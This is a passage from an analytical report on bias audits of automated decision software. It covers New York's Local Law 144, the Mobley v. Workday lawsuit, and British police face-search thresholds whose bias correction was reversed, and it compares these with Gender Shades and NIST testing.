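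The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, who report this, work for DCI Consulting Group, which has an interest in stricter enforcement.

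The department's approach changed in 2026 under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive investigations, because the department has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a focus on algorithmic decisions. In a speech in the autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public yet. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

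### Whether an audit has stopped a biased tool

There seems to be no public example of an employer that withdrew or changed a tool because of an audit under Local Law 144. Such cases may exist, since the law doesn't require vendors or employers to report them. A vendor could correct its software after a poor result in a draft audit, before publication, and an employer could quietly cancel a contract.

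The law's clearest effect came from the requirement to audit rather than from the audit results. Columbia News Service reported in 2024 that some employers had stopped using the tools. This protected applicants from any biases in those tools, but it meant that human recruiters screened them instead, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters' decisions.

Employers and critics both find fault with the law's wording, but they want different changes. When the department drafted its rules, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked in a public comment for clarification of what an audit had to include (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). Mayuga later conceded that the term "bias audit" was undefined when the council passed the law. Business groups now have similar objections to the council's newer bills on artificial intelligence. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing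 on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies can't estimate the cost of complying with standards nobody has written yet, and that broad definitions would cover routine software.

Gerchick and colleagues also want clearer standards but would expand the law's requirements. Employers would have to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and auditors would examine more characteristics, including age, disability and pregnancy. The audits would have to show results at the thresholds employers use and estimate the effect of missing data.

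Registration would solve the problem of finding the audits, but it would not by itself prevent harm, because an employer could register a terrible result and keep using the tool. The law would also need a consequence for bad results. Banning any tool with a ratio below 0.8 would be a poor choice, since many low ratios in small groups would be due to chance, and a ban could push employers towards setting quotas. A duty to investigate low ratios and publish an explanation seems more reasonable.

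### What Mobley v. Workday has found so far

Local Law 144 audits don't cover age or disability, two of the grounds in the best-known lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and employers decide whom to reject.

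The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the claim that its tools have unequal effects. Mobley can sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but only over what its own AI does, not over criteria that employers set, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*.

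In May 2025, Judge Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. In July 2026, Lin refused Workday an early appeal on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the existing group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

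The evidence in the Workday case has some of the same gaps as the New York audits. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the data belong to the employers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the records the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages, so their expert could not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people.

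The company also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected or ignored them. Comparing their applications can't show whether the features made rejection more likely, because it leaves out the applicants who succeeded.

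A lawsuit can cover more kinds of discrimination than a New York audit and can lead to compensation or an order to change the software. But nearly four years after Mobley sued, the court still has no measurement of the tools' effect on older applicants. An annual audit that included age could have provided one much sooner, if employers had recorded applicants' ages.

### Duties to test elsewhere

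The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Before selling it, a developer must examine the training data for possible biases, document how the system performs and assess whether it meets the act's requirements. The developer can usually do this assessment itself, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

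Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required employers to assess the impact of high-risk systems and take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes reasonable care as still the standard, but the article also gives the original law's start date, so its account of the new law may be unreliable.

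Other states rely more on liability than on compulsory tests. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Mills reports that since October, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing but doesn't have to.

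## British police face searches: bias measured after years of use

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the software behind their national face searches was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the photograph showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. They ordered a stricter setting that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the next month.

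Police had by then been running these searches for about ten years. They search the Police National Database, which pools records from every force in the country and holds about 19 million pictures of people detained at police stations. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, runs the database with the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results.

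### How a search produces a suspect

An officer starts with a picture of an unidentified person, perhaps from a security camera, a doorbell or a phone. The software compares the face with every custody photograph, gives each photograph a similarity score, and lists the highest-scoring ones. A trained operator reviews the list. If the operator thinks one of the faces matches, an investigating officer reviews the match and is supposed to look for other evidence.

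A search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if police have never photographed the suspect, because some photograph in the database will always be the most similar to the camera picture. With a threshold, the software returns only photographs that score above it. Suppose the camera picture is blurred, so the suspect's own custody photograph scores only 0.86, and a stranger's scores 0.82. A threshold of 0.80 returns both, 0.85 returns only the suspect, and 0.90 returns nobody. If the suspect isn't in the database, a threshold of 0.80 returns only the stranger.

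The direct harm of a false match falls on a stranger, who may become a suspect for resembling the person in the camera picture. The stranger is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person police are looking for.

### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, while it was also working to increase the number of searches. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the version of the company Cognitec's program that police were using. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives the full results.

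The test used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who were actors, film extras and police cadets. Some pictures were in the style of custody photographs, and others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The test database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

The database contained the volunteer's own custody-style photograph in 3,513 searches. With no threshold, the software ranked that photograph first in 3,510 of them. The laboratory left the photograph out of the database for another 3,914 searches, so anyone the software returned was a false positive. The table shows how often the software found the right person in the first set of searches and how often it returned a wrong person in the second.

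| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Black | Asian | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers, 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers and 0.04 per cent for white volunteers. For Black women it was 9.9 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. An audit by race alone would not have shown how much higher the rate was for Black women than for Black men.

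The size of the bias depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 shrinks the gap in false positive rates between Black and white volunteers from 39 percentage points to about 5.5, but increases the ratio from about 4 to more than 100. The ratio at 0.80 is very uncertain because the margin of error on the rate for white volunteers is as large as the rate itself. This suggests that all the false positives among white volunteers came from one person's photographs. The gap is still much too large to be due to chance.

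Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false positives but makes the rate of missed matches differ between groups. The software then found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white ones and 87 per cent of Black ones. A missed match helps a guilty suspect but harms the victim, so it isn't obvious which group this puts at a disadvantage. At 0.85, false positives almost disappear and the software still finds about 97 per cent of both Black and white volunteers. The rate of correct matches is less than two percentage points lower than at 0.80.

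Real searches are harder than these. The volunteers' photographs were generally sharper and better posed than camera footage, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so the software has far more chances to find a lookalike. If each comparison were independent, a 1 per cent chance of a false positive in a search of 180,000 photographs would rise to about 65 per cent in a search of 19 million. The true increase is probably smaller, since many people appear in the database several times, but the laboratory error rates still can't be assumed to apply to police searches.

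### Who appears on the list

The laboratory also estimated whom searches would wrongly return if the people police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people they arrest. The arrest shares below come from the official counts it used. The other columns show who ranked first in the results when the right person wasn't in the database.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
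|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

The threshold reduces wrong matches for every group, but it also makes the shares less equal, so anyone who checked only the shares would conclude that it had made things worse. Without a threshold, every one of 100 such searches returns a wrong person, and 19 return an Asian man. With a threshold of 0.70, only 13 return anyone, and three or four of those return an Asian man. The number that return a white man falls most, from 47 to about four.

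These shares also reflect the test database, which had as many Black women as white men. The real database presumably contains many more white men, so they would make up a larger share of false matches there than in the table.

### A correction that lasted a month

The Home Office had earlier signs of the problem. Its own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied by race, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The journalists also obtained documents from the police chiefs' council about what happened after the laboratory's findings arrived in September 2024.

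The council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed its decision the following month. According to the documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell the journalists which threshold police now use. The Home Office does say that, at the operational setting, more than 99 per cent of searches for someone in the database find the right person. In the laboratory's results, searches reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below.

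The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't measure how many useful leads police lost, because a possible match can be wrong. Suppose police photographs behaved like the laboratory's. Even the strictest setting in the table finds 92 per cent of people who are in the database, so if 14 per cent of searches still produced a match, at most about 15 per cent were for someone in it. At least 41 of the 56 per cent of searches that originally produced a match would then have returned only wrong people. But blurred pictures lower the scores of correct matches too, so some of the lost leads were probably good. Police could have checked how many matches between the two thresholds had led to a confirmed identification, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

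In the spring of 2025, the public still did not know about the test. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the police inspectorate urged forces that spring to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation that had a usable image.

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, nearly 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard about it only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

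### The case for the lower setting

Police argue that people are harmed when a search misses a match. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes with a face search, compared with around fourteen days without one. The factsheet also gives the example of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used the software on footage from the bus and other cameras and arrested him within 48 hours, and he was jailed for life.

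The other part of the argument is that the software doesn't decide anything. Two people have to look at a match before police act on it, and the Home Office describes the results as intelligence, not evidence. On this view, a false positive takes up a few moments of an operator's time, while a missed match may leave a rapist at large, so police should prefer a long list with some wrong faces to a short one that leaves out the right face.

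That is a sensible way to set a threshold if the human checks work. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents. This is limited evidence that the checks work, because nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. Three police and crime commissioners and a deputy mayor with the same role, who would normally speak for the public on such matters, attributed the absence of known harm to luck rather than design (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*).

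The laboratory did not test the operators. Their task is hard because the software picks even the wrong faces out of millions for their resemblance to the suspect. Even if the operators made no mistakes, the burden would still be unequal, because groups with more false positives would have more of their members' faces examined in connection with crimes they had nothing to do with.

In November 2026, the inspectorate published the first official review of the checks, which the Home Office had requested. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without doing enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and some had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Someone could therefore become a suspect through an unrecorded search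 that matched a photograph police should have deleted.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent of them returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the old 56 per cent, so it does not suggest that police have gone back to the stricter setting, although the council may have counted differently in 2024.

### A new algorithm and a promised law

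The Home Office's long-term plan is to replace the current program with one made by the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Idemia's program on the same volunteers' photographs and found no differences in performance between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational tests early in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, now says forces can start using a new algorithm in 2027.

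That announcement describes the replacement as "without bias". The ministry had earlier said, more carefully, that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation". But the old program also had such settings for false positives. It produced no false positives at 0.90, and the gaps between groups at 0.85 were not statistically significant. The laboratory also tested a live camera system from another company, Corsight. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant differences at two of the three thresholds it covers. The new program will be an improvement only if police can use it at a fair setting without losing the leads they want.

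Face searches have a good chance of avoiding the conflict between fairness criteria seen in the COMPAS dispute. That conflict arose because base rates differed between groups and nobody can predict reoffending perfectly. Whether two photographs show the same person is already a fact, and software can come close to judging it correctly every time. A more accurate program can reduce false and missed matches in every group at once.

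Police might not have needed a new supplier to reduce the bias. They were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its upgrades since then have greatly reduced the bias, but the laboratory tested only version 5.5.

The government also plans a new law under which an independent watchdog would oversee police use of face recognition and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Any such technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog would take over and extend the work of existing oversight bodies. William Webster, who holds one of those posts as Biometrics and Surveillance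 Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether a particular use was acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough money. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he said he was waiting for the details in the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not yet put before Parliament.

### Gender Shades and the American tests

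An earlier test of face software led to quicker corrections. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8 per cent (Microsoft), 34.5 per cent (Face++) and 34.7 per cent (IBM) of darker-skinned women.

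Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after those results became public, and described it in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17.0 per cent at IBM. Two companies that the first study had not named had higher error rates, 22.5 per cent at Kairos and 31.4 per cent at Amazon.

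This suggests that naming the companies helped, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Kairos and Amazon, so those two may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers would use, and some of their improvement may be limited to photographs of that kind. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding them in a database, so a company could fix one without changing the other.

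The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the kind of matching that police use. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, examined 189 algorithms and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) still gives that range for NIST's results. For database searches, though, NIST found that some of the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate.

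Large differences in false match rates between groups persist in newer software. The best-performing system in March 2025 falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, according to a Federation of American Scientists figure quoted by CaraComp and apparently based on NIST's continuing tests. Both rates may be tiny. If the men's rate were one in ten million comparisons, the women's would be about one in 28,000, which hardly matters for unlocking a phone. But a search through 100,000 photographs of similar women would return three or four false matches on average, while the equivalent search for the men would return about one in every hundred searches.

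### Why one correction lasted and the other didn't

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ were able to improve their products for darker-skinned women without making them worse for anyone else, so they had no reason to bring back the old versions. The police correction, however, took away three-quarters of the results officers were used to getting. The people it protected didn't know it existed, and officers only had to persuade their own chiefs to restore the old setting.

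Buolamwini and Gebru also published the companies' names with their error rates, so customers and journalists could compare products and check later whether they had improved. The police, by contrast, reversed their correction while the findings were secret. If the Home Office had published them in September 2024, the chiefs would at least have had to defend the change in public, and the ICO could have asked how many of the lost leads were real.

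Publishing the results doesn't guarantee a correction either. A year later, police are still waiting for the new algorithm, and the inspectors still found the software more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Police can also suspend a system, as Essex Police did with its live face recognition cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). But one force can pause its own cameras more easily than police nationwide can give up a database search they use 25,000 times a month.

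The promised duty to test for bias would not have prevented the reversal, since the Home Office had already paid for a good test. Ministers did not mention thresholds when they announced the law. To make a correction last, the law would have to require approval of the threshold as well as the software. Before lowering the threshold, police would have to publish the error rates for each group at the new one and get the watchdog's agreement. Police who needed more leads could still argue for a lower threshold, but they would have to show how many of the extra matches identified the right person.
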